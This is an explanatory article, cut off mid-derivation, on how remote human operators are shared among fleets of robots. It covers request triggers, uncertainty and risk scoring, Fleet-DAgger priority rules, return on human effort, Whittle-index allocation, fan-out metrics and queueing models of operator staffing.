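# How remote human helpers are shared among fleets of robots

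## How robots in a fleet call for remote help

In remote assistance, people help robots from a distance. Robots that usually work on their own still run into situations that their software handles badly, such as a jammed drawer or an oddly shaped garment. A company that runs many robots can keep a few people on duty and connect each of them to whichever robot needs help. Warehouse and driverless-taxi companies already do this, and *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists Amazon, Nimble, Plus One, Waymo and Zoox as examples. Remote assistance has since reached homes. *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026) reported that a laundry-folding robot was shipping to buyers around San Francisco, with remote staff who step in when it gets stuck. According to the maker's FAQ, quoted in Reece (2026), the robot's successor also uses remote help.

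In this field, a fleet is a set of robots that run the same policy in separate places. The policy is the learned program that turns what a robot senses into actions. An operator is a remote person who helps the robots, and a request is a robot's call for an operator. The robots share the same few operators but, unlike robots in a swarm, do not cooperate with one another.

### The life of a request

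Suppose a robot is emptying a dishwasher while nobody is home. It puts away the plates, then reaches for a glass jug that has slipped behind a saucepan. Little in the policy's training data looks like this. Software on the robot continuously scores how unfamiliar the situation is and how likely a failure is. When one of these scores crosses a threshold, the robot stops or slows its arm and sends a request for remote help.

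Many practical systems use cruder triggers. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) worked with robots that explore tunnels. Their simple comparison rule raises an alert when a robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in more than 12 seconds, or has covered no new ground for 10 seconds. Such a rule can detect that a robot is already stuck, but not that it is about to drop a jug. Operators also tire of alerts when they get too many, so Jiang and colleagues trained a system on records of past missions to send an alert mainly where a person's help was likely to get the robot moving again.

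The request joins a queue. If an operator is free, help can start almost at once. Otherwise, the robot waits, and the fleet's software picks which robot the next free operator will help, for example by giving each robot a priority score. The waiting time runs from the request to the start of help.

How much the wait matters depends on the state the robot stopped in. A safe stop is a state that a robot can reach and hold without help and without endangering anyone. The dishwasher robot is probably in one if its gripper is empty and its wheels are braked, but it may not be if it is holding the jug half out of the rack above a tiled floor. The robot's build also matters. One interviewee told Scientific American that a humanoid falls down when it loses power, and thought a wheeled base with arms was a much easier way to make a robot safe.

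*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens in a twelve-robot laboratory system once an operator takes the call. The robot's software discards its queued movements, which are out of date by then, and puts the robot in standby. The system notifies the operator and sends that robot's camera feed to the operator's virtual-reality headset. The robot follows the operator's commands as soon as the link is live.

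In the kitchen, the operator first has to work out what the robot was doing, what it is holding, and what the jug has caught on. This counts as part of the service time, which is how long an operator spends on one request. The Fleet-DAgger model leaves it out by assuming that operators have perfect awareness of every robot and lose no time moving between them, which Hoque and colleagues list among the model's limitations.

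The operator tilts the saucepan, frees the jug and sets it on the counter. Control then has to return to the robot, and a careless rule would switch it back and forth repeatedly. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) returns control only when the policy proposes an action close to the operator's and the estimated risk has fallen below its median level. The risk must be far higher to trigger a request, and this gap makes each spell of help longer and interruptions fewer. Fleet-DAgger sets a minimum time that an operator must stay with a robot for the same reason.

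### Advice, teleoperation and hard resets

In remote advice, the operator answers a question and the robot still decides and moves by itself. The operator might tell the dishwasher robot to leave the jug and carry on with the cutlery. In the tunnel missions, operators placed waypoints on a map and the robot found its own way to them.

AVSC (2023), an industry group for automated-vehicle safety, describes remote help for driverless vehicles as guidance without direct control, which a vehicle can request when it meets certain triggers. If the system can't handle a situation, the vehicle has to be designed to bring itself into a "minimal risk condition", the road equivalent of a safe stop. The British standards body BSI (2023) also excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from its definition. Companies describe their operations similarly. Waymo's remote staff "do not directly control,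 steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), and Aurora says that its specialists give its driverless trucks extra context but do not operate them. Under definitions like these, a late answer only delays the vehicle, because the vehicle has to stay safe without one.

In teleoperation, a remote operator directly controls the robot's movements. This can solve problems that answering a question cannot, such as getting a jug out from behind a pan. But it is more demanding, because video and commands must arrive promptly and the operator needs skill. Zhai and colleagues report that training a good teleoperator often takes weeks or months. Waymo allows only a separate response team in the United States to move a stopped vehicle remotely.

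A robot can ask a person a question before asking them to take over. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) compares three arrangements on a robot arm: a person who watches and steps in, a robot that calls for a takeover whenever copies of its policy disagree, and a robot that first asks a clarifying question and calls for a takeover only if none of its candidate movements would do the task. The robot that asked clarifying questions needed the least human intervention, partly because the experimenters counted a question as a single step of human effort, on the grounds that answering is easier than steering.

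A hard reset puts a failed robot back in a workable state, and a remote person often cannot do this alone. In the physical Fleet-DAgger experiment, four robot arms pushed small cubes towards targets. A remote person could choose an arm's next push over the Internet with a keyboard, but if the cube hit the boundary or slid into a corner beyond the arm's reach, somebody had to move it by hand. The twelve-robot laboratory has a second person on the floor for such cases, and the software locks the robot while that person works beside it.

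A home has no staff on site, so if a jug breaks or the robot tips over, the operator can look at the damage through the camera and call someone, but the robot must then wait for the householder or a technician. The main reason to have robots ask for help early is that a minute of teleoperation before a failure can save hours of waiting afterward.

### Who decides that a robot needs help

In the oldest arrangement, called human-gated control, a person watches the robot and takes over when they see something go wrong. Researchers still use it to train fleets. In one of the methods in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers 96 robots, an operator monitors execution and takes over when the policy needs correcting. Someone watching can notice mistakes that no score detects. Zhai and colleagues rely on this, and argue that after long hours of watching, the person on the floor becomes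 the best judge of when the policy is about to fail.

A person who watches one robot that needs three minutes of help an hour spends the other 57 minutes looking at a robot that is doing fine. Watching several at once would use that time better, but people do it poorly and get tired, according to Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023). The article describes an alternative in which the robots ask for help, so nobody has to watch them, and suggests that one person could then help ten or more robots.

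The ThriftyDAgger study compared two ways of deciding when a person should help a robot. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots that had to thread a ring over a peg. When the participants watched all three robots and decided when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. When the robots asked for help under the ThriftyDAgger rules, they completed 9.2, and the participants played a memory card game between requests.

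Participants also tried two older methods in which the robots ask for help, and neither improved on watching. One did about as well, at 5.1 tasks. The other did worse, at 3.0, and interrupted people about 22 times per session, compared with 8 for ThriftyDAgger. Nobody could watch every robot in a large fleet, but the gain from having robots ask depends on whether they ask at the right moments. The study used only three simulated robots, so its results may not hold for a hundred real ones.

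The two arrangements can also be combined. In the HELP system, the person on the floor can start a takeover by pressing a key, or a network can start one when it predicts that a takeover is due. The network learns from the moments when the person pressed the key, which serve as examples of robots that need help, and from moments of ordinary running, which serve as examples of robots that do not.

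When robots request help themselves, the operator ratio (the number of robots per operator on duty) can rise well above one. HELP runs twelve robots with two people, only one of them remote. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. This somewhat overstates the ratio because it counts every vehicle in the fleet, not just those on the road.

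### How software estimates uncertainty and risk

Uncertainty is an estimate of how unfamiliar a situation is to the policy. A common way to estimate it is to train several copies of the network, each on a different random sample of the same human demonstrations, and measure how much their outputs differ. The outputs vary more in situations the demonstrations cover poorly, because the copies had too little shared data there to learn the same response.

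Each copy proposes an action, which is a list of numbers such as how far to move the gripper in each direction. The software computes the variance of each number across the copies, then averages these variances. If three copies propose moving the gripper 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 centimetres to the right, the variance is about 0.007. If they propose 2 centimetres left, no movement and 2 centimetres right, it is about 2.7, some 400 times as large. For a robot that chooses from a small set of actions, Fleet-DAgger instead uses a single network and measures how evenly it spreads its probability across those actions.

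A robot can fail even in a familiar situation. Hundreds of demonstrations may show a glass being set on a crowded shelf, so that all the copies produce similar actions, but a centimetre's error will still knock something over. The robot therefore needs a separate estimate of risk, which is the probability that it is heading for a failure it cannot undo alone.

Another network, usually called a critic, estimates risk. It trains on records of past runs to predict how a run will end, given the current situation and the movement the policy is about to make. In ThriftyDAgger the critic's output, *Q*, is the chance that the robot will reach its goal, with later success counting for less, and the risk score is 1 − *Q*. During training, the critic's target output is 1 if the next moment in a recorded run is the goal. Otherwise the target is the critic's own estimate for the next moment, multiplied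 by a discount factor below 1. Over many passes, information about how runs ended spreads back to earlier moments.

Fleet-DAgger's critic instead predicts the chance that a robot will reach a state from which it cannot continue, such as after a fall or a dropped object. This is closer to risk in the sense used here. A robot that hesitates over a pile of socks and never finishes counts as high-risk if risk means not reaching the goal, but low-risk if it means getting into a state from which the robot cannot continue.

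Either score needs a threshold, which Hoque and colleagues set from a budget. The person in charge chooses the share of time steps at which the robot should ask for help, say 1 per cent, and the software sets each threshold so that only 1 per cent of the scores recorded so far lie above it. In simulation, this came reasonably close to the target, with unfamiliarity triggering requests at 1.15 per cent of steps and risk at 0.79 per cent. The method is convenient, but its thresholds reflect how much help is available rather than how dangerous a situation is. If a fleet halves its budget, its robots stop asking for help in some situations where they used to ask, even though those situations are no safer.

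### A fleet of one hundred

If 100 home robots each send one request an hour on average, the fleet produces 100 requests an hour, or about 1.67 a minute. If each request takes three minutes of an operator's time, including the time to understand the scene, the load is 1.67 × 3 ≈ 5. The load is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the service time in minutes, and it equals the average number of operators kept busy.

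These are round numbers, and the load depends heavily on them. The maker of the laundry robot says corrections last 5 to 10 seconds, according to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*, but the operator also has to connect and look around. If 10 seconds were the whole service time, one operator would be busy for little more than a quarter of the time with all 100 robots. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) extrapolates from measurements on a single robot and estimates that ten robots would keep one operator busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on which of four laboratory tasks they were doing. Ten of the home robots would take up 50 per cent, so the example describes a fleet that needs a fairly large amount of help.

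*Reverse to Advance* also warns that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. Five operators for the 100 robots, an operator ratio of 20, would match the load exactly only if requests arrived in a steady stream. But requests come unevenly, with none for some minutes and then eight almost together.

Suppose all six operators on duty are busy when two more requests come in. One is from the robot with the jug half out of the rack. The other is from a robot that has been stopped in front of a closed bedroom door for ten minutes. Which robot should get the next free operator, how long will the other have to wait, and is it safe while it waits?

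## The view that good ranking lets a few people help many robots

Ryan Hoque, Ken Goldberg and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, think a small staff can look after a large fleet of robots if software chooses well which robot gets the next free operator. They regard operators' attention as the scarce resource in a fleet.

Hoque's doctoral dissertation, *Scalable Lifelong Imitation Learning for Robot Fleets* (2024), makes the fullest case for this view. Robots need data from large deployments to become reliable, but they are not yet reliable enough for large deployments. Hoque's solution is "supervised autonomy", in which robots mostly work alone and hand over to a person in unusual situations. A company can then start its service immediately, have each person look after several robots, and gradually increase the robots' share of the work.

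Sharing human helpers among robots is only worthwhile if there are few helpers, so they have to choose which robots to help. Their time is more valuable at some points in a task than at others. Hoque distinguishes stretches where almost any movement will do, such as moving a gripper through empty space, from stretches that demand precision, such as threading a needle. Each choice also affects the robots that get no help, since a robot that has fallen over does no work until someone picks it up.

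According to Robohub, companies have had to use ad hoc rules to decide when robots should hand over control, because academic research had mostly studied one robot with one person. The Berkeley group wanted a precise definition of the problem and a metric for comparing rules. In its experiments, the group's proposed rule scored up to 8.8 times as high on that metric as the alternatives.

### The fleet-learning problem

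Fleet-DAgger, a paper by Hoque and colleagues, defines a problem in which *M* operators share a fleet of *N* robots, and *N* is much larger than *M*. At each of a series of equal time steps, a robot is in some state, which covers everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. The robot acts, its state changes with probabilities that depend on the state and the action, and it may earn a reward, such as 1 for completing a task. This model is a Markov decision process. All the robots do the same kind of task, but they may start from different states.

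A robot that has failed cannot make further progress. In the simulations, a humanoid failed by falling down, a four-legged robot by coming to rest on its torso or knees, and a robot hand by dropping its cube. Operators give a failed robot a hard reset, which takes a fixed number of steps, and teleoperate any other robot they go to.

The goal is to find an allocation policy, a rule that determines at every step which operator helps which robot. It can use the states of all the robots, the current robot policy, the previous assignments, and records such as how long each session has lasted. Its output is a matrix with a row for each robot and a column for each operator. An entry is 1 if that operator is helping that robot and 0 if not. No row or column may add up to more than 1, so each robot has at most one operator and each operator helps at most one robot.

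There are more than a billion ways to pick six robots out of 100, and the choice recurs at every step. Each choice also changes which robots will need help later, because the software adds every teleoperated step to the training data for the shared policy.

### Return on human effort

To compare allocation policies, the researchers proposed a measure called return on human effort:

return on human effort = E[ (*M* / *N*) × Σ*r* / (1 + Σ*h*) ]

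Here *r* is the reward that all the robots together earn in one step, and Σ*r* is the sum over all the steps the fleet operates. *h* is the number of operators helping a robot in a given step, so Σ*h* is the total human time spent helping. The paper writes *h* as the squared Frobenius norm of the assignment matrix, which is the sum of the squares of its entries. Every entry is 0 or 1, so this counts the 1s. The added 1 avoids a division by zero if nobody helps. E is the expected value, or average over many possible runs, since chance affects each one.

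The factor *M* / *N* adjusts for the number of robots and operators. Apart from the added 1, the measure equals the average reward per robot divided by the average helping time per operator.

Suppose the fleet of 100 home robots, with six operators on duty, finishes 400 chores in an hour. The operators spend 300 minutes helping, on 100 requests of three minutes each. With a reward of 1 per chore and time in minutes, the return on human effort is 0.06 × 400 / 301, or about 0.08. If the robots improve and need only half as much help for the same chores, the return rises to about 0.16.

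The measure would also rise to 0.16 if the company put twelve operators on duty and they spent the same 300 minutes helping in total, even though the robots would have done no more work. The formula counts only the time operators spend helping, not the time they spend waiting for a call, which the company also pays for. The measure therefore works best for comparing rules within one fleet whose staffing stays the same.

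### How Fleet-DAgger assigns operators

Fleet-DAgger avoids searching through a billion combinations by scoring each robot separately. At every step, its software does the following:

1. It computes a priority score for each robot from the robot's state and the current policy.
2. It keeps operators where they are if they are in the middle of a hard reset or have not yet reached the minimum time for a teleoperation session.
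3. It sorts the other robots from the highest score to the lowest and drops those with a score of zero.
4. It sends each free operator to the next robot on the list until it runs out of operators or robots.

After the minimum session, an operator stays with the robot if it still ranks high enough, and otherwise moves on. In the simulations, the minimum session and the hard reset each lasted five steps.

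A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if operators are idle. Zeros are common because the software sets any uncertainty or risk below a threshold to zero. Without the threshold, operators would always be helping some robot, and the human time in the formula would grow for little benefit.

The method is easy to run because robots can join or leave the fleet without changing the other robots' scores, and an extra operator can take the next robot on the list. But each score depends only on the robot's current state and the policy, and none of the paper's rules accounts for how long a robot has waited. The robot at the closed bedroom door could stay there all afternoon if robots with higher scores kept appearing. A fleet could fix this by adding a term to the score that grows with waiting time, but it would then sometimes help a robot that needed help less.

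### Three ways to rank the robots

Fleet-DAgger is a family of methods that differ in how they compute the priority score. Two of its scoring rules come from earlier work on one robot with one person.

The first ranks uncertain robots from most to least uncertain and puts failed robots after them. It adapts *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), a method for training a robot safely under an expert's supervision. That method lets the learner act only if copies of its policy roughly agree with one another and their average action is close to the expert's. Menda and colleagues reasoned that experts avoid dangerous states, so a state that looks unlike the expert's demonstrations is probably closer to danger. By this reasoning, uncertainty can stand in for risk without a model of the hazards. A fleet robot working alone has no expert's action to compare with its own,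 so the fleet version uses only the disagreement between the copies.

The second rule combines uncertainty with the chance that the robot will not complete its task. It adapts ThriftyDAgger, in which either score could trigger a request by itself. To rank robots by a single number, the software rescales both scores using their running averages and typical spread, then takes a weighted sum. Robots above a threshold come first, and failed robots again come after them.

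The third rule, the researchers' own proposal, puts failed robots first because they do nothing until someone resets them. Uncertain robots come next because the policy has few or no examples to follow in their situations. Robots at risk of failing come last, and helping them is meant to steer them to safety before they need a hard reset.

This third rule has an exception: for the first 250 to 2,500 of 10,000 steps, depending on the task, failed robots score zero and stay where they are. A poor policy would soon make them fail again, and the researchers preferred to use operators' time for teleoperation, which produces training data. In a simulator, this only leaves robots idle, but a paying customer's robot would be left lying on the kitchen floor while the company's operators trained other people's robots.

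Later work has changed how robots are scored more than how they are ranked. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) keeps the first rule but replaces its measure of uncertainty, since copies of a policy can disagree simply because there are several good ways to do a task. *Diffusion Policy for Interactive Fleet Learning with Scalable Human Supervision* (Shen, 2026) ranks robots by the loss of a diffusion model, a type of network that can represent several good actions for the same situation.

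### Six robots and two operators

Suppose six home robots share two operators. Robot 1 has tipped over. Robot 2 has encountered a folding chair unlike any in its training data. The first operator is helping Robot 3, which was confused by a pile of toys, and is two steps into a session that must last at least five. Robot 4 is putting a wine glass on a crowded shelf, a familiar job that often goes wrong. Robots 5 and 6 are folding towels without trouble. The second operator has just become free.

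The scores below are invented. For simplicity, the second and third rules use the same chance of failure, and robot 1 counts only as failed. The thresholds are 0.05 for uncertainty, 0.5 for chance of failure and 1 for the combined score.

| Robot | Uncertainty | Chance of failure | Uncertain, then failed | Combined score, then failed | Failed, then uncertain, then at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
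| 1, tipped over | none | failed | 2nd | 3rd | **1st** |
| 2, unfamiliar chair | 0.12 | 0.3 | **1st** | 2nd | 2nd |
| 3, toys | 0.08 | 0.2 | keeps its operator | keeps its operator | keeps its operator |
| 4, wine glass | 0.03 | 0.8 | no help | **1st** | 3rd |
| 5, towels | 0.01 | 0.1 | no help | no help | no help |
| 6, towels | 0.02 | 0.1 | no help | no help | no help |

Each rule sends the free operator to a different robot. To calculate the combined score, suppose uncertainty has a running average of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and the chance of failure has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Robot 2 is then 3 standard deviations above average on uncertainty and about 0.7 above average on chance of failure, for a total of 3.7. Robot 4 scores 0 and 4, for a total of 4, and narrowly wins. If the company gave uncertainty twice the weight, robot 2 would win easily.

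Under the researchers' rule, the second operator spends the next five steps on robot 1. The first operator reaches the minimum time with robot 3 after three more steps, then moves to robot 2, which is more uncertain than robot 4. Robot 4 has no operator for at least five steps, and waits longer if robot 3 is still uncertain. If robot 4 drops the glass while waiting, it counts as failed and moves from the bottom of the list to the top.

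Under the first rule, robot 4 would get no help even if a dozen operators were free, because the rule has no risk score and the robot's uncertainty is below the threshold.

The example also relies on the model's convenient assumption that any operator can perform a hard reset. In a real home, the proposed rule would assign the only free remote operator to a robot that mainly needs someone to visit it in person.

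### Ranking robots that do not learn

Fleet-DAgger's scores measure how much trouble a robot is in, but not how much an operator could help. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) instead rank robots by the benefit of helping them. Their method is for robots whose policies stay fixed.

In their simulations, robots travel through a city from one waypoint to the next. At each waypoint a robot is either working or stuck in a fault, and it stays stuck until an operator frees it. The software is given the probability of every change, with and without an operator. Each step adds a penalty of 2 for a working robot and 4 for a stuck one, plus 0.75 if an operator is helping. Penalties stop when the robot arrives. The aim is to keep the total penalty low, with later penalties counting slightly less.

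This is a restless bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler choosing which slot machines to play, and "restless" means that the machines keep changing even when nobody plays them. Solving the problem exactly requires considering every combination of robot states. With seven waypoints, one robot can be in 15 states, so nine robots have more than 38 billion combinations.

The Whittle index is a shortcut for deciding which robots to help. A robot's index is the hypothetical fee per step of help at which helping and not helping are equally good, so it measures the value of an operator's time at that robot. The software computes the index for each robot separately and sends the *M* operators to the robots with the *M* highest positive values.

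A robot stuck on the last leg of its route and left alone incurs a penalty of 4 per step for ever, which adds up to 400 if each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before. If each step of help frees the robot and completes the route with probability *p*, the index is 396*p* − 0.75. A robot with a *p* of 0.9 has an index of about 356, and one with a *p* of 0.1 has an index of about 39. Both are equally stuck, but the operator goes to the one that is easier to free. This makes good use of the operator's time, but a robot in a difficult and possibly dangerous position may have to wait.

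In tests small enough to solve exactly, with up to four robots and two operators, the index rule's cost stayed within 1.13 times the optimum. In larger tests, it also beat a reactive rule that sends operators to stuck robots at random. With nine robots and three operators, it took under two millionths of a second to choose, while a method that looks two steps ahead took about a minute. The review *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) describes similar methods for sending repair crews to failing machines and for treating casualties after a disaster.

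To use the index rule, a company would have to know how often its robots fail in each situation and how often operators can rescue them, and these figures would change whenever it updated the robots' policy. The index also exists only if raising the fee for help never makes help worthwhile in a state where it wasn't before. This condition held for 940 to 999 of 1,000 randomly generated problems, depending on how much weight later outcomes received.

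*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies software agents that share one person's attention. Simply answering the most important question first is optimal if only the person can supply the answers, every answer takes the same time and the agents have no other work to do. Ranking becomes harder when an agent might find the answer itself while it waits. This can also happen with home robots, since a robot at a closed door stops needing help when somebody opens it.

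Ranking robots works less well when the helper has to travel. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) considers one person who walks around a farm freeing robots stuck between rows of crops. Unlike with teleoperation, the time needed to reach the next robot depends on which one the person helped last, so the best robot to help now depends on where the others are.

The method treats the farm as a network. Each stuck robot has a value, which is the extra distance it is expected to cover if the person frees it. Each path has a cost in walking time, weighted by the price of labour. The software looks for the tour with the largest total value minus cost, and may leave out robots that are not worth the walk. The person sets off towards the first robot on the tour, and the software plans again at the next step. An extra term favours robots that have covered less of their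 route, because the job ends only when the last robot finishes.

Ji and colleagues tested this on five simulated fields. With six error-prone robots, the work took an average of 906 steps under the planner, compared with 929 when the person always went to the nearest stuck robot and 1,190 when the person went to the one with the best immediate return. But robots waited longer for help than under the nearest-first rule, because the planner delayed some visits to improve the overall route. A company that sends a technician by van to reset fallen home robots would face the same trade-off, since the method that finishes the day's work soonest may leave some households waiting longer.

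### Output and harm

The return on human effort rises with output per unit of human time. Harm lowers it only if the harm reduces output or takes up operators' time. Suppose the fleet of 100 robots can use either of two rules, and operators spend 300 minutes helping in both cases. With the first rule, the robots finish 400 chores and break nothing, which scores 0.080. With the second, they finish 440 chores but break ten jugs, which the householders sweep up themselves, and the score is 0.088.

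Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that a fleet could have another objective, such as minimising failures in a safety-critical environment. Their formula can also include harm, because the reward can be negative. A company could subtract 5 for every broken jug and much more for an injury. But in the experiments, the reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

Changing the reward would not be enough, because the priority rules are fixed. The researchers wrote them by hand and used the reward formula only to measure how well each one did. With a penalty for broken jugs, the proposed rule would score lower but still send its operators to the same robots, unless somebody also changed the order of the list.

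That order puts risk last because unfamiliar situations may be dangerous in ways that the risk score misses. In the ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues argue that software should trust a learned risk score only in situations close to its training data, so it makes sense to deal with unfamiliar situations first. The risk scores in the fleet simulations also had few failures to learn from. The initial data covered nearly 20,000 steps for each task but included only 376 falls by the humanoid, 63 falls by the four-legged robot and 47 drops by the hand.

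In a home, however, the proposed order can be the reverse of what safety requires. A robot that has fallen and is lying still can often wait ten minutes with no loss except the work it would have done, but one about to drop a glass can be helped only in the next few seconds. The fallen robot should come first if it is lying against a heater or blocking a door, yet the rule gives all failed robots the same priority regardless of such hazards.

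The simulations also set a hard reset at five steps, the same as the shortest teleoperation session, so letting a robot fall took no more of an operator's time than a short rescue. Where a reset requires a technician's visit, risk might deserve a higher place in the ranking, even for a company that cared only about output.

### Instant switching and perfect awareness

The Fleet-DAgger paper explicitly assumes that operators are perfectly aware of every robot and can switch between robots instantly. It also assumes that all operators are equally good and behave alike, that all robots have the same possible states and actions and do not affect one another, and that every hard reset takes the same time. Finally, it assumes that the robots' steps are synchronised and the network has no delays. In the simulations, the operators were trained programs that did have perfect awareness and could switch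 instantly.

Later research relaxed some of these assumptions. In a physical experiment by Datta and colleagues, two people pushed blocks around an obstacle in opposite directions, so the policy had to learn from people who worked differently. But Hoque's dissertation, two years after the original paper, still listed the assumptions of instant switching, perfect awareness and a network without delays among the fleet model's limitations.

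Assuming that people switch between robots instantly can change which rule looks best. The earlier ThriftyDAgger paper includes switching time in its formula for the burden on a person, *B* = *C* × (*L* + *I*), where *C* is the number of interruptions, *L* is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and *I* is the number of steps of help per interruption. Suppose one rule causes ten interruptions of 5 steps each and another causes four of 15 steps. If switching takes no time, the first rule has the smaller burden, at 50 steps against 60. If each switch takes 20 steps, the first rule's burden is 250 steps and the second's is 140. The return on human effort leaves *L* out, so it can favour a rule that keeps moving people from robot to robot.

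Perfect awareness and a network without delays matter most for the robots at risk. An operator who needs 20 seconds to understand the scene cannot stop a glass from falling five seconds from now, however high the robot ranks. The robot has to stop by itself in time or request help much earlier.

Ranking also depends on each robot's score reflecting how much trouble it is in. Hoque writes that machine-learning models are generally "ignorant of their own blind spots". A robot that is confidently doing the wrong thing may score zero, and Fleet-DAgger sends nobody to robots with that score.

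Even with perfect scores, a ranking only determines which robots wait. In the six-robot example, four robots were in trouble and there were two operators, so every rule left two robots without help. Better ranking can reduce requests over time by preventing failures and choosing help that improves the policy, but it cannot add a third operator to help with the wine glass.

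## The view that enough staff matters more than good ranking

Ranking calls cannot free an operator any sooner, so researchers who treat remote help as a staffing problem start with how many operators a fleet needs. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, calculated how many remote drivers American cities would need if a tenth of all vehicles were driverless. In their models, nobody ranks the calls, and a vehicle that calls when every remote driver is busy either waits its turn or gets no help. Daw and Hampshire (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, study how the number of remote agents affects the help's reliability and the vehicles' safety.

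Two kinds of research support this view. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how quickly delays grow when operators are almost always busy. Experiments with people who supervise several machines show that helping a robot occupies a person for longer than the help itself takes.

### What a new order can change

Suppose two robots are waiting for one operator, and each needs three minutes of help. Whichever goes second waits three minutes longer, so the average wait is the same either way. In longer queues too, no ranking changes the average wait or the average length of the queue if operators never sit idle while a robot waits and the order ignores how long each request will take.

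Ranking can shorten the average wait if the software can predict how long each robot will need help. Suppose one robot needs 10 seconds of help and another needs five minutes. If the operator takes the short request first, the waits are 0 and 10 seconds, an average of 5. In the opposite order, the average is 150 seconds. But the Fleet-DAgger rules rank robots by how much trouble they are in, and a robot in serious trouble may well need help for longer than most.

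Order also matters when waiting makes a problem worse, as when a robot is about to drop a glass. So the claim that ranking only reorders the queue is strictly true only for requests that don't get worse with waiting, such as one from a robot at a closed door.

### Fan-out and neglect time

The number of robots that one person can handle at once is known as fan-out. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, proposed a simple formula for it:

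fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot keeps making progress after a person gives it an instruction. Interaction time is how long the person spends on the robot, including the time to choose it, understand its situation, plan what to do and give the command. If a robot works for ten minutes on one minute of attention, the formula gives a fan-out of 10.

A related measure is neglect time, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use to measure a robot's autonomy. It is the average time a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. If a robot keeps working while the person instructs it, its activity time is the neglect time plus the interaction time, and the formula becomes:

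fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The threshold used to define neglect time usually concerns performance, so a robot with a long neglect time isn't necessarily safe on its own. For example, a cleaning robot may clean well while blocking a fire exit.

Olsen and Wood tested their formula with simulated robots searching a maze. Each person had 18 robots, and the researchers counted how many were moving at any time. People kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when the robots could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when they could plan a short way ahead. Activity time rose in about the same proportion, as the formula predicts if each interaction takes equally long.

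The test is weaker than it looks because the researchers could not measure interaction time directly. They calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out, then checked whether the results were similar for all three kinds of robot. They were, until people used a smaller display that required scrolling, which raised the calculated interaction time by 25 to 46 per cent, depending on the robot. A company can therefore gain capacity by improving the interface as well as by adding operators.

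In the fleet of 100 home robots, each robot works for about 57 minutes of every hour and needs help for the other three. The basic formula gives a fan-out of 57 / 3 + 1 = 20, which implies five operators. The load is also 5, so all five would have to be busy every minute of the day. The formula gives the largest number of robots one person could handle if each robot called exactly when the previous one stopped needing help, so it doesn't allow for two robots calling at once.

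Neglect time also depends on the person. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), twelve people used teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze within eight minutes. People with only a few robots often corrected them before the robots needed it, so each robot spent less time alone. The formula's predicted fan-out therefore rose almost in step with the number of robots in the test, but teams of four to six did best.

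The same experiment gives some support for ranking. The more robots people had, the less often they chose the one that most needed attention, according to the researchers' estimates. Software that picks the next robot could avoid these mistakes and would also save the time people spend deciding.

### Regaining awareness

An operator who has just freed a jug in one kitchen may next see a robot halfway through making a bed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, call the effort of understanding the new scene cognitive reorientation. They could not measure it separately, because mouse clicks showed when an operator selected a vehicle but not when the operator understood its situation.

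Researchers measured three kinds of delay in an experiment where twelve people each supervised four simulated military aircraft. The aircraft flew planned missions by themselves but needed new plans when something unexpected happened. After selecting an aircraft in trouble, people took an average of 81.5 seconds to send it a solution. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds when the person was busy with another one. When a person failed to notice that an aircraft needed attention, the delay averaged 264 seconds.

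Unnoticed trouble made up 63 per cent of all the waiting in quieter sessions and 72 per cent in busier ones. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the busier sessions, this cut the predicted number of aircraft per person by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software people used. The cut was smallest for the most automated version, which fired weapons by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

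These percentages may not carry over to home robots. Only three people used each version of the software, and the missions ran several times faster than in real life. Also, when a robot's scores detect a problem and it sends a request, the operator doesn't have to notice the problem first. But the operator must still understand the scene, which probably takes longer when every robot is in a different home.

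The revised formula wrongly counts a robot's waiting time as time the operator has used, although the operator may be helping another robot then. This may be why its predictions were too low when Crandall and Cummings tested it on their maze robots, although those predictions varied less with team size than the basic formula's. Modeling the queue directly is a better way to estimate how long robots wait for a shared group of operators.

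### How long 100 robots wait

The standard formula for this is Erlang C. It assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that no robot gives up waiting, and that service times vary widely, with many short and a few long. If the average is three minutes, about 5 per cent of requests take more than nine.

Let λ be the number of requests per minute, μ the number one operator can complete per minute, and *c* the number of operators. For the 100 robots, λ is 1.67 and μ is 1/3, so the load is *a* = λ / μ = 5.

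Suppose there are six operators, and *k* robots are waiting or getting help. In the long run, this number must rise from *k* to *k* + 1 as often as it falls back. The probability of *k* + 1 is therefore the probability of *k* multiplied by *a* / (*k* + 1), or by *a* / *c* once all the operators are busy.

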